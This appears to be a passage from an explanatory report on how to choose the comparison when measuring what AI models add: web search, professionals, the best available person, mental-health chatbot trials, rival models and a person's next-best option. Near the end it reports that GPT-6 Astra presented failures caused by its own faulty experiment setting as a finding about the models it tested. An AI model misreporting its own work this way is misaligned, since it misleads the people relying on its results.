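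Clicks are a poor measure of how much a search helps the searcher. Someone may leave a results page because the summary answered their question or because they gave up, and may click because they found a useful source or because the page didn't tell them enough. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that neither clicking nor leaving consistently indicates success.

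Agarwal and Sen therefore also asked people about their experience at the end of the two weeks. The control group and the group without overviews gave practically identical ratings, averaging about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of people in these groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure whether it had changed.

The AI Mode group gave average ratings of about 3 on the same questions and clicked through to websites less than either of the other groups. Many of its members uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory. They suspect that the ratings would have been lower if the people who left had answered. The extension also sent every search to AI Mode, including searches for which nobody would choose a conversation. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks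 reach 68% as AI features expand* reports Google's announcement that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users. People who choose it for some searches may well benefit, even if people who have to use it for every search do not.

Other experiments from 2026 had similar results. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, discusses a paper by Wang, Gleason and colleagues that gives its two findings in its title, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. In a field trial described in *Studie* (Dobler, 2026), people who had only AI Mode for a week clicked on websites 18.8 percentage points less often.

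### What satisfaction ratings can miss

The ratings are not enough to support Radsch's conclusion that overviews give users nothing. People were rating two weeks of Google as a whole, and most of their searches would have had no overview in either group. An overview that saved ten seconds on some of the others might be worth having without raising anyone's rating from a 4 to a 5.

She also argues that users gain nothing from overviews, since visitors to websites stayed as long, and left immediately as often, with or without overviews. But this evidence covers only people who clicked. If overviews help, they should mostly help people who find the answer in the summary and never visit a website.

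Ratings can overlook harm as well. In the experiment with cars, people using the model rated their results as reliable as people using the search engine did, although more than half of the model's users had just made a wrong choice because of the model's error. They had not noticed the error, so their ratings did not reflect it. To detect that kind of harm, researchers need tasks with known answers. The experiments on Google had none because people were searching for whatever they liked.

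Users also find it hard to judge the range and quality of sources. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. It found that answers from AI search varied less than those from traditional search and cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones. References nevertheless made people trust the answers more. A person who reads one confident summary does not see the disagreement that a list of ten links might have revealed, and has no reason to report dissatisfaction.

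A two-week trial also can't show what happens to the websites. If fewer people visit them, their owners have less reason to produce the information that both search engines and models rely on. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. Search may therefore get worse partly because of AI, as programmers' unaided work may, and models compared against it would look more useful than before.

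### Which searcher, and which search

The baseline for web search depends on how well a person searches. One tenant knows to look for the official guidance and finds it in a minute, while another with the same browser reads three forum posts about a different country's law. As with unaided work, a model will probably help the second tenant more, provided they can use it well.

Active Site's data offer weak evidence of such differences. On one task, people in the internet group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed. The link was not statistically significant in the model group, but the estimates for the two groups were almost the same size, and a direct test found no sign that the benefit of models depended on reasoning skill. The reasoning test also did not measure skill in searching. A trial could test participants' search skills before assigning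 them to groups, and train them in search as Active Site trained participants to use models.

"Search" has also changed meaning in the past few years. Agarwal and Sen's three groups all used Google, but one got links, one got links with summaries, and one got a conversation with a model. A researcher who compares a chatbot with "Google" could mean any of these. The last two include a language model, so using either contaminates the control group if that group is meant to work without AI.

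Researchers can deal with much of this by listing each tool the control group may use. Hong and colleagues published such a list for their internet group, with reasons, and its main entries are below.

| Resource | Internet group's access |
|---|---|
| Search engines, with AI summaries blocked | Yes |
| Websites and videos, including Wikipedia and YouTube | Yes |
| Research databases, online courses and textbooks | Yes |
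| Forums, question-and-answer sites and social media | Reading only |
| Chatrooms, messaging and email | No |
| Language models | No |

The list lets readers see how this baseline differs from the one they would choose, though it doesn't prove that the baseline was right. Most people who search today would see AI summaries, which the trial removed. A novice at home could also post a question on a forum or email someone who knows the answer. Hong and colleagues ruled this out in both groups because they wanted to study people working without outside help. Readers who think a real novice would ask for help can see that the trial compared models only with information already online.

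## A human expert, or the best person available, as the baseline

When someone needs more than a search engine can offer, their alternative to a language model may be another person. Assessors disagree about which person to use as the baseline. Some choose a qualified professional because they think the task should be done to that standard. Bad advice about suicidal thoughts, for example, can do as much harm to someone who could never have afforded a psychologist as to someone who could. Others choose whoever could actually have helped, which might be a school counsellor, a friend or nobody.

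### Mollick's standard

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, argued for using the best available person as the baseline in *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He wrote it when GPT-4 was the strongest model most people could use. He argued that billions of people already had access to such models, and that nobody, including the companies that made them, knew exactly what they were good or bad at. He therefore proposed asking whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do a better job than the best human who is "actually able to help in a particular situation".

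Mollick's first example is a business co-founder. About a third of Americans have had an idea for a company in the past five years, but few act on it. An experienced co-founder would help but is hard to find, and a badly chosen one can ruin the business. He spent 20 minutes with ChatGPT producing ten business ideas, a name, a pitch and a working mock-up of a website. He then had the model play a high school teacher and criticise the product. He thinks a good human mentor would have done better, but many would-be founders don't have one.

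Mollick's second example is a coach. Regular debriefs can improve a team's performance by up to 25%, yet few teams hold them. He wrote instructions that make GPT-4 lead a team through a debrief, asking what the goal was, what happened and why, and what the team would do differently. He admits he has only "hints and intuitions" that AI meets his standard in either case. He considers the experiment safe enough because people still make the decisions.

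Mollick was more cautious about education, health care and mental health, because he did not think the models of the time could handle any of them well or safely. But he pointed out that people were already using the models for all three, and that "for many people, the Best Available Human is nobody."

Availability matters for the AI too. Mollick could assume that a child in Uganda had the same model as Goldman Sachs, because Microsoft offered GPT-4 free in about 169 countries. That assumption is now weaker. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), free users of its ChatGPT Work product get a mid-range model called Terra, while most subscribers can choose the stronger Sol. A test of Sol against the best available human is weak evidence of how much AI would benefit someone who can only use Terra.

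### How GDPval compares models with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses qualified professionals as the baseline. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and at least three other people reviewed each one. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal memo. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

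For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional and chose the better one. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. A single comparison took more than an hour. Two graders judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, so much of the judgment is a matter of taste. The graders may also have recognised some models by their style.

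Models produce this work very quickly, but someone has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − *w*) × professional's time

Here *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, estimated by its win rate. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. The expected time with the model is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so working with it is 1.12 times as fast as working without it.

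| Model | Win rate | Speed if nobody checks | One try, then redo | Retry until good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of these models, but it would have slowed a professional down, because most of the checking would have been wasted. GPT-5's work cost 474 times less than a professional's before checking, but using it made a task only 1.18 times cheaper when the professional tried it once, checked the result and redid the work if necessary. The calculation leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work, which makes the model look worse, and the cost of disastrous mistakes, which makes it look better.

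Models have improved greatly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives these shares of wins or ties against professionals:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

If a professional could accept 85% of a model's first attempts and each step still took the same time, the formula gives about 174 minutes per task, making the professional 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, unless checking also became quicker.

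More recent results often omit the comparison with a professional. OpenAI's July announcement of GPT-5.6 gives only an Elo rating, which ranks models by their results against each other, and the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses the same tasks, with a rating of 1866 on a scale that fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600. These ratings don't show how either model compares with a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues had already suggested that increasingly strong models could replace the human baseline.

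*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by Mercor, a company that sells benchmarks, comparing Claude Opus 5 with twelve licensed accountants. The accountants, who had about five and a half years' experience, worked through four sets of month-end accounts and scored about 37% on average. The model scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The cost per requirement met was $10.35 for the accountants and $0.21 for the model.

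Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model alone scored perfectly, so its help could not be distinguished from handing it the work. The accountants' scores were low partly because of the test. The test's designers had made the tasks hard so that models would fail, and had expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. Overlooking one number could ruin a whole answer. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and did not know the company, whereas in a real job they would have had both advantages. "A professional" is therefore an imprecise baseline, since an accountant working alone on unfamiliar files may do much worse than the same accountant at work.

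### People who could not have hired the professional

Suppose a bakery owner needs a cash-flow forecast to show a bank. An accountant's forecast would be worth 100 to the owner before the fee, and the owner's own spreadsheet is worth 40. A model produces a forecast worth 105, which is 5 more than the accountant's. But if the owner could never have afforded an accountant, the right comparison is the spreadsheet, and the benefit is 65. A weaker model's forecast worth 80 would be worse than the accountant's and still leave the owner 40 better off than with the spreadsheet.

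A win rate therefore doesn't measure the owner's benefit. It also doesn't show how far apart the two forecasts were, since a narrow win and a huge one count the same.

The owner may get less from the model than a professional would, because the owner might not know which details matter in a request. People who knew exactly what to ask for wrote GDPval's requests. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut those requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

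The owner also can't check the result as a professional would. GDPval's time savings depend on a professional who spends nearly two hours looking for faults and then redoes the work that fails. An owner without an accountant may send a faulty forecast to the bank. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. The raters most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's, and work like that might be a great help to someone with nothing better. But about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

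Workplace use of a model provides another check on the benchmark. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business departments tended to increase their use of its strongest models more when GPT-5.6 had improved more on their kind of GDPval task. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

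### Mental-health chatbots

The choice between the two baselines matters most where professionals are scarce and mistakes are serious, as in mental health. Trials of therapy chatbots usually use one of three comparisons. In a waiting-list trial, the control group gets nothing during the study and the chatbot afterwards. In a trial with an active control, the other group gets something that takes up time and might help, such as a booklet or a self-help course. In a therapist trial, the other group sees a human professional.

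Researchers often report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

#### A waiting-list trial

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

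| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Heinz and colleagues calculated their effect sizes (*d*) from odds ratios and reported 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders. Dividing the 3.5-point difference in depression by the roughly 6-point spread of people's changes gives a smaller effect, 0.58. Comparing two trials therefore requires checking that both calculated *d* in the same way.

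People on the waiting list also got better, and by week eight their depression scores had fallen more than half as much as the Therabot group's. Some people seek help when they feel at their worst and would have improved anyway. So even where no person is available to help, a chatbot benefits people only if they improve more with it than they would have without help. The researchers also monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, which nobody does for a person confiding in an ordinary chatbot at home.

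#### Why waiting lists produce larger effects

A person on a waiting list knows that help is coming and may put off other steps, such as seeing a doctor or joining a support group. They may also be disappointed that they have to wait. These reactions may explain why people on waiting lists did worse than untreated people in the analyses that Freedland and colleagues cite.

People with the chatbot get attention, a daily routine and a reason to expect improvement, all of which can help whatever the chatbot says. They also know which group they are in when they fill in questionnaires about their symptoms, and may give the answers they think the researchers want. An active control can provide some of the same attention and hope, so less of their effect is counted as a benefit of the chatbot.

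The measured effect of human therapy also depends on the comparison group. In *How Effective Are Cognitive Behavior Therapies for Major Depression and Anxiety Disorders?*, Cuijpers, Cristea and colleagues (2016) pooled trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They found large effects against waiting lists but only small to moderate ones against usual care or a placebo pill. An effect of 0.8 against a waiting list therefore doesn't show that a chatbot matches a therapist with an effect of 0.5 against usual care.

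#### An active control and a therapist

In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety Using a Fully Automated Conversational Agent*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks with either Woebot, an earlier chatbot, or an electronic book about depression. Woebot reduced depression more, with an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety fell in both groups, with no clear difference between them.

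That effect is about half of Therabot's published one, but the change of control group can't explain all of the difference, because Woebot followed a script and was not a language model, and its users were students who had it for only two weeks. The trial is an example of a fairer comparison, but it doesn't show how a current model would do against the same book.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists. The participants were 104 women with anxiety disorders living in war zones in Ukraine. One group used the chatbot daily, and the other had an hour of therapy three times a week.

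| Fall in anxiety | Therapist | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton scale | 45% | 30% |
| Beck scale | 50% | 35% |

The chatbot fell short of the professional standard by 15 percentage points on both measures. It might still be the right choice by Mollick's standard for a woman whose town has no therapist left. But the trial doesn't establish this, because it had no untreated group. Some of the 30% improvement might have happened anyway, since people on Therabot's waiting list also improved. The baseline was also unusually demanding, because three hours of therapy a week is far more than most patients get.

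### Waiting time, price and delay

A therapist may be only partly available, because the first appointment is four months away or because the person can't afford the fees for long. An assessor can account for this by adding up the help the person receives over a fixed period.

Suppose that therapy gives someone 10 points of relief a week, beyond any recovery that would happen anyway, that a chatbot gives 3, and that the wait for a therapist is 16 weeks. Suppose also that relief stops when the help does, which is probably unfair to therapy.

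| What happens over one year | Weeks with chatbot | Weeks of therapy | Total relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, then has therapy | 0 | 36 | 360 |
| Uses the chatbot while waiting | 16 | 36 | 408 |
| Uses the chatbot and joins the list 10 weeks late | 26 | 26 | 338 |
| Waits, but can afford only 10 weeks of therapy | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Uses only the chatbot | 52 | 0 | 156 |

Therapy is more than three times as good as the chatbot in any given week, but over a year the chatbot alone gives more relief than therapy the person can afford only briefly. For someone who can afford therapy all year, using the chatbot while waiting for it to start adds 48 points.

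The third row illustrates a common objection to the availability standard, that a cheap substitute may delay proper help. Someone who feels a little better may put off joining the list. Each week of delay replaces 10 points of relief with 3, so a delay of about seven weeks cancels the chatbot's benefit. Mollick similarly warned that people might grow so used to AI that they would ignore expert advice when it finally arrived.

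A chatbot could delay someone from seeing a doctor or persuade them to go sooner, and an assessor shouldn't assume either without data. A trial can measure the effect, but only if it runs long enough and records whether people seek other care. In their trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, Heinz and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, which is too short to find out whether using it made someone less likely to see a therapist that year.

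People also misjudge who is available. Someone awake at three in the morning may believe nobody can help because they don't know about a free crisis line. Another person may count on a clinic without knowing that it has stopped taking new patients. Mollick's would-be founders may have the same problem. Fewer than half of the people with a business idea had done even a web search about it, so some of those without a mentor may not have looked for one. To identify the best available human, an assessor should therefore ask local services when they could next see someone and what they charge, as well as asking the person.

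### What is available and what people ought to have

A more serious objection is that the availability standard makes a weak tool look good wherever services are poor. Suppose two towns have the same chatbot, which gives each user 156 points of relief a year. In the first town, residents can start seeing a therapist within two weeks and get 500 points a year, so someone who uses the chatbot instead loses 344. The second town has no therapist, so the chatbot is a gain of 156. If the first town closes its clinic, the chatbot's measured benefit there changes from a loss of 344 to a gain of 156, although the chatbot is no better and every patient is worse off.

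A health minister could then cite the chatbot's success as a reason not to reopen the clinic. Critics who insist on the professional standard want to prevent this. They think people with depression ought to have proper treatment, and that an assessment that takes the shortage as given helps to excuse it.

Defenders of Mollick's standard can reply that if a regulator bans the chatbot in the second town because it is worse than a therapist, residents lose 156 points of relief and still have no therapist. Requiring the chatbot to meet a standard that nobody in town can meet protects residents only if the chatbot is worse than no help at all.

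This reply is convincing for the resident, who can't open a clinic, but much weaker for the minister, who can hire therapists. The right comparison for the minister is between what the same money would buy in each case. If one therapist costs as much as chatbots for 2,000 people and can treat 50 patients a year, the therapist provides up to 25,000 points of relief and the chatbots up to 312,000. The minister might well buy the chatbots for most people. But the total doesn't show which patients a chatbot can't help or might harm, and a few of them may need the therapist more than the other 2,000 need the chatbot.

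People who apply the availability standard can also overlook that a tool may be worse than no help. A chatbot that encourages suicide isn't worth using, even for someone with nobody else to turn to. Mollick called for careful study of whether AI meets his standard in mental health before anyone deploys it there. To show that it does, researchers would need to compare the chatbot with whatever care people can actually get, and to count the people it makes worse as well as measure the average change.

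## Another model as the baseline

Someone choosing between two subscriptions, or deciding whether to pay for an upgrade, will use a language model whatever they decide. They need to know how much better off they would be with one model than with the other. Comparing each model with no AI doesn't help them much, because both may beat that baseline by a similar amount.

### Total value and marginal value

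A model's *total value* to a person is what they gain from it compared with having no model, and its *marginal value* is what they gain compared with the model they would otherwise use.

Suppose a freelance translator earns £2,000 a month without AI and could subscribe to either of two models.

| | Monthly earnings | Subscription | Left over | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 | |
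| Model A | £2,600 | £20 | £2,580 | £580 |
| Model B | £2,640 | £100 | £2,540 | £540 |

Model B has a total value of £540, but its marginal value over A is 2,540 − 2,580 = −£40. B helps the translator earn slightly more, but someone who already has A would lose money by switching. An advertisement claiming that B is worth £540 a month would be accurate for a translator without AI but misleading for one who has A. The translator also cannot add the two total values and expect £1,120 from buying both, because the two models do mostly the same work.

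The comparison should be with the model the person would actually use, which may not be the best one on the market. If the translator's clients forbid A for confidentiality reasons, the choice is between B and nothing, and £540 is again the right figure.

### Thirteen models in one experiment

The experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) includes both comparisons. Its 500-plus participants were split roughly evenly between managers, consultants and data analysts. Most came from Prolific, a website that finds people for research studies. All had at least a year's experience in their field, and 79% had three years or more.

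Merali randomly assigned each participant to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The models differed in release date and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them). After a practice run, participants did tasks typical of their profession, which took about 26 minutes each. In one, data analysts used test results to judge whether an online grocer should adopt a new checkout page. In another, managers planned how to stop losing clients and drew up a schedule in a spreadsheet.

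Experienced people from the same field graded the work on a scale up to seven. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 if it scored five or more, so their total earnings per minute reflected both speed and quality. With any AI, the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91 and total earnings rose from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, an increase of 146%. The gain in earnings was $1.58 a minute on tasks that needed only analysis and writing. On tasks that also required other software or several long documents, the gain was $0.34 a minute, which could be due to chance.

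The 146% depends heavily on its denominator, $0.73. Merali used a regression to adjust the averages for profession and task, and the $0.73 is the regression's constant, which normally describes one reference task rather than the whole control group. Before adjustment, the control group averaged $1.34 a minute and the gain was $0.96, or 71%. The adjustment barely changes the gain in dollars but doubles the percentage.

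Participants with AI also finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average earnings per minute probably rose so much partly because a few very fast workers can pull the average up. Someone who finishes a $15 task in 5 minutes earns $3 a minute, while someone who takes 25 minutes earns $0.60.

#### What a stronger model added

Merali reports that each year of progress in models cut the time per task by 8%. This figure doesn't cleanly measure how much newer models improve on older ones, because it includes the control group, who had no AI. The analysis puts them at the start of the trend by treating them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The trend would therefore have sloped downwards even if all 13 models had saved the same amount of time.

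Merali also compared AI users only with each other, which leaves 316 results. The table shows those estimates next to the gains from having any model.

| Outcome | Any model instead of none | Ten times the training compute, among AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings per minute | +$1.06 | +$0.22 |
| Earnings per minute before bonuses | +$0.56 | +$0.12 |
| Grade on analysis and writing tasks | +0.82 | −0.03 |

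All the gains in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of the differences in the last column is. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so a tenfold increase took about 15 months. The experiment can't rule out a useful gain from a stronger model, because the 95% interval for total earnings implied by Merali's standard error runs from a loss of $0.20 a minute to a gain of $0.64. The top of that range is still well below the $1.06 that people gained from having any model.

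People with AI scored about 4.35 on the analysis and writing tasks whichever model they used, although the models' answers without a human improved with compute. Merali suggests that people may aim for work that is good enough rather than the best the model can produce. Participants also had only a basic chat window with limited access to tools, so the experiment may understate what the stronger models could add.

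These doubts also apply to Merali's forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The forecast starts from an 81% gain in earnings per minute before bonuses, which has the same denominator problem, and then compounds the 8% a year.

### A model withdrawn for 19 days

In June 2026 a US export control directive banned access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the ban to estimate what the stronger model added. Hua tracked 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub before, during and after the ban, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout.

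Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3) and the number merged per week by 2.4% (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). Neither result is statistically significant, though a firm would pay for a gain near the top of the second range. In a study of a software company, He and colleagues estimated that AI tools as a whole had raised developers' output by 46%. The two studies followed different developers, but the contrast between their results resembles the one in Merali's data.

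Hua's measure counts difficult and trivial changes equally, so it could miss a benefit that shows up mainly in difficult work. Some developers may also have put off their hardest jobs until Fable 5 came back. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes such an uneven benefit in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). He thinks the newer Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and he prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. He uses Fable 5.2 for long, complex or difficult tasks. Someone who rarely has such tasks could get almost no added benefit from Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5.

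### How cheap near-equals change the baseline

A model's marginal value can fall without the model getting worse. Suppose a free model appears that helps the translator earn £2,600 a month, as much as A does. A's total value is still £580, but its marginal value over the free model is −£20, because the translator would pay £20 for the subscription and earn no more.

Prices have been falling fast enough to make this common. Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

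The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, before competitors and better technology bring the price down. If so, a new model's advantage over cheaper ones is largest at its release, and a study that takes a year to publish will describe a choice people no longer face.

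*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the rate that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, the level of performance and how the researchers measured price. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A benchmark price leaves out the time a person spends checking the answer, and that time hasn't fallen as much as the price.

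A leading model can soon have near-equals, as GPT-6 Astra did. On 9 September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had tied for first place on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Twenty days later, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol came within one point of Astra, at $0.72 per task against Astra's $3.26 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*, 2026). By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Within ten weeks, a customer whose work resembles those benchmarks had little reason left to pay for the original Astra.

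Models with equal scores on an index can still differ in ways that matter to one person. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher overall than GPT-6.1 Sol but 3 points lower on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, mostly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions. The two models cost the same per token, but a programmer who relied on such answers might have been worse off after upgrading.

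### Testing two models on one person's own work

A person can use a blind paired comparison to find out which of two models suits them better. They collect tasks from their recent work and give both models each task in the same words. A friend or a short program removes the models' names from the answers and shuffles the order within each pair. The person picks the better answer in each pair and learns which model wrote which only after judging them all.

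The models' names need to stay hidden because reputation affects people's judgment. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reported in 2026 that users' evaluations of models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. A person who has just paid for an upgrade expects it to be better, and may rate it higher for that reason.

If the two models are equally good for this person, each should win about half the pairs. But chance produces a split of 12 to 8 or wider in about half of all 20-pair tests between equal models, so a small lead is weak evidence. Researchers usually choose a sample size that meets two standards. If the models are equal, the test should wrongly find a difference no more than 5% of the time. If one model really is better by a specified amount, the test should detect it 80% of the time. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

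n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

Here *p* is the share of pairs the better model would win in the long run. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard, applied in both directions because either model might be better, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% standard. For a win rate of 80%, the formula gives [(0.98 + 0.336) ÷ 0.3]², or about 20 pairs.

| Better model's true win rate | Pairs needed | Time at five minutes a pair |
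|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 20 | under 2 hours |
| 70% | about 50 | 4 hours |
| 60% | about 190 | 16 hours |
| 55% | about 780 | 65 hours |

With 20 pairs, one model must win at least 15 to meet the 5% significance level. The person should choose the number of pairs beforehand, since stopping as soon as one model is ahead makes a false result more likely. Ties don't count towards the total, so if a quarter of the pairs are ties, it takes about 27 tasks to get 20 pairs with a winner.

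Few people will spend 65 hours choosing a subscription, and they rarely need to. If one model wins 11 of 20 tasks and the other wins 9, a true win rate of 80% for either is very unlikely, and the person can reasonably choose the cheaper one. Twenty tasks are too few when a rare mistake would be serious, because an error that a model makes on one task in 50 has about a two-thirds chance of not appearing in them. The person also has to judge whether the winning answers were better by enough to justify the price.

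Organisations can also compare models on their own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, so the average score gave Epoch no reason to prefer either, but they made different mistakes. Astra ran an experiment with a setting that left 22% of the runs without an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. An organisation that mostly needs charts would learn more from the results on the chart task than from the average.

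### The cost of changing models

Switching models takes time even when the new subscription costs no more. A person may have to move saved instructions and documents, reconnect other software and learn where the new model tends to go wrong. If that takes six hours and the new model saves ten minutes a week, the person breaks even after 36 weeks, and they may be considering another switch by then. An employer has to multiply those six hours by the number of staff.

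Some of what people know about using a model applies only to that model. *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for Anthropic, advises users to delete instructions such as "think carefully" because Opus 5.5 already thinks before every reply. It also recommends handing over a whole task at once and describing what the finished work should look like. Someone who learned to break work into small steps for an older model might get less from the new one until they drop the habit. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) gives developers advice on checking compatibility before switching models and on measuring results on their own work.

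A paired test can favour the model a person already uses, because they have learned to write requests that suit it. They can reduce this bias by spending a few days with the new model first, then writing the best request they can for each model. Using identical requests instead shows what would happen if they switched immediately and changed nothing else.

Learning to use a model well can also help more than replacing it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which improving users' skill raised performance more than upgrading from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. Those models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. Still, someone considering a switch can compare it with spending the same time getting better at using the model they already have.

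## The person's next-best option as the baseline

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, offers a way to pick among the baselines. The model should be compared with whatever the person would do without it, so the right baseline depends on the choice they face.

Suppose the tenant has to answer the landlord by midnight and can only guess or search the web. Searching is the better of the two, and using the model gains 15 over searching. If everything else is the same but the answer is not due until tomorrow afternoon, the tenant can visit the free legal clinic, and using the model would lose 60 compared with going there.

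A tenant who knows about the clinic will go there and ignore the model, so having access to the model makes no difference to them. Using it would leave this tenant 60 worse off than going to the clinic.

### The value of having the option

Let *A* be the set of options open to the person without the model. At midnight the tenant's A contains guessing and searching. In other cases it might include asking a colleague, paying a professional, using another model or leaving the task undone. The value of access is:

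value of access = expected worth of the person's choice from A plus the model − expected worth of their choice from A

Expected worth is the average net worth over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is.

The value of access can't be negative for someone who always picks the best option and pays nothing for having the extra choice. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any task, and let *b* be the expected worth of the best option in A. Without the model, the person gets *b*.
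2. Let *m* be the expected worth of using the model. Everything in A is still available, so the person now picks the larger of *b* and *m*.
3. If *m* is larger, access gains them *m* − *b*, which is more than zero. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway and gain zero.
4. Since access never loses anything on any task, its total over many tasks can't be negative.

A tenant may be right to choose the model and still get a wrong answer, but over many such choices the gains outweigh the losses.

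Most importantly, the proof fails if the person chooses badly. It also fails if having the choice has a downside, such as a subscription fee or the time spent deciding whether to use the model, or if the model's arrival makes the other options worse. If the clinic closes because most tenants now ask a chatbot, a tenant who would have gone there loses out without choosing the model.

### When people choose badly

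Suppose someone has 100 tasks. Compared with the best option in A, the model saves 10 minutes on each of 60 tasks and adds 20 minutes to each of the other 40.

| How the person chooses | Uses on the 60 tasks where it helps | Uses on the 40 tasks where it hurts | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the model | 60 | 40 | 600 − 800 = −200 |
| Tosses a coin | 30 | 20 | 300 − 400 = −100 |
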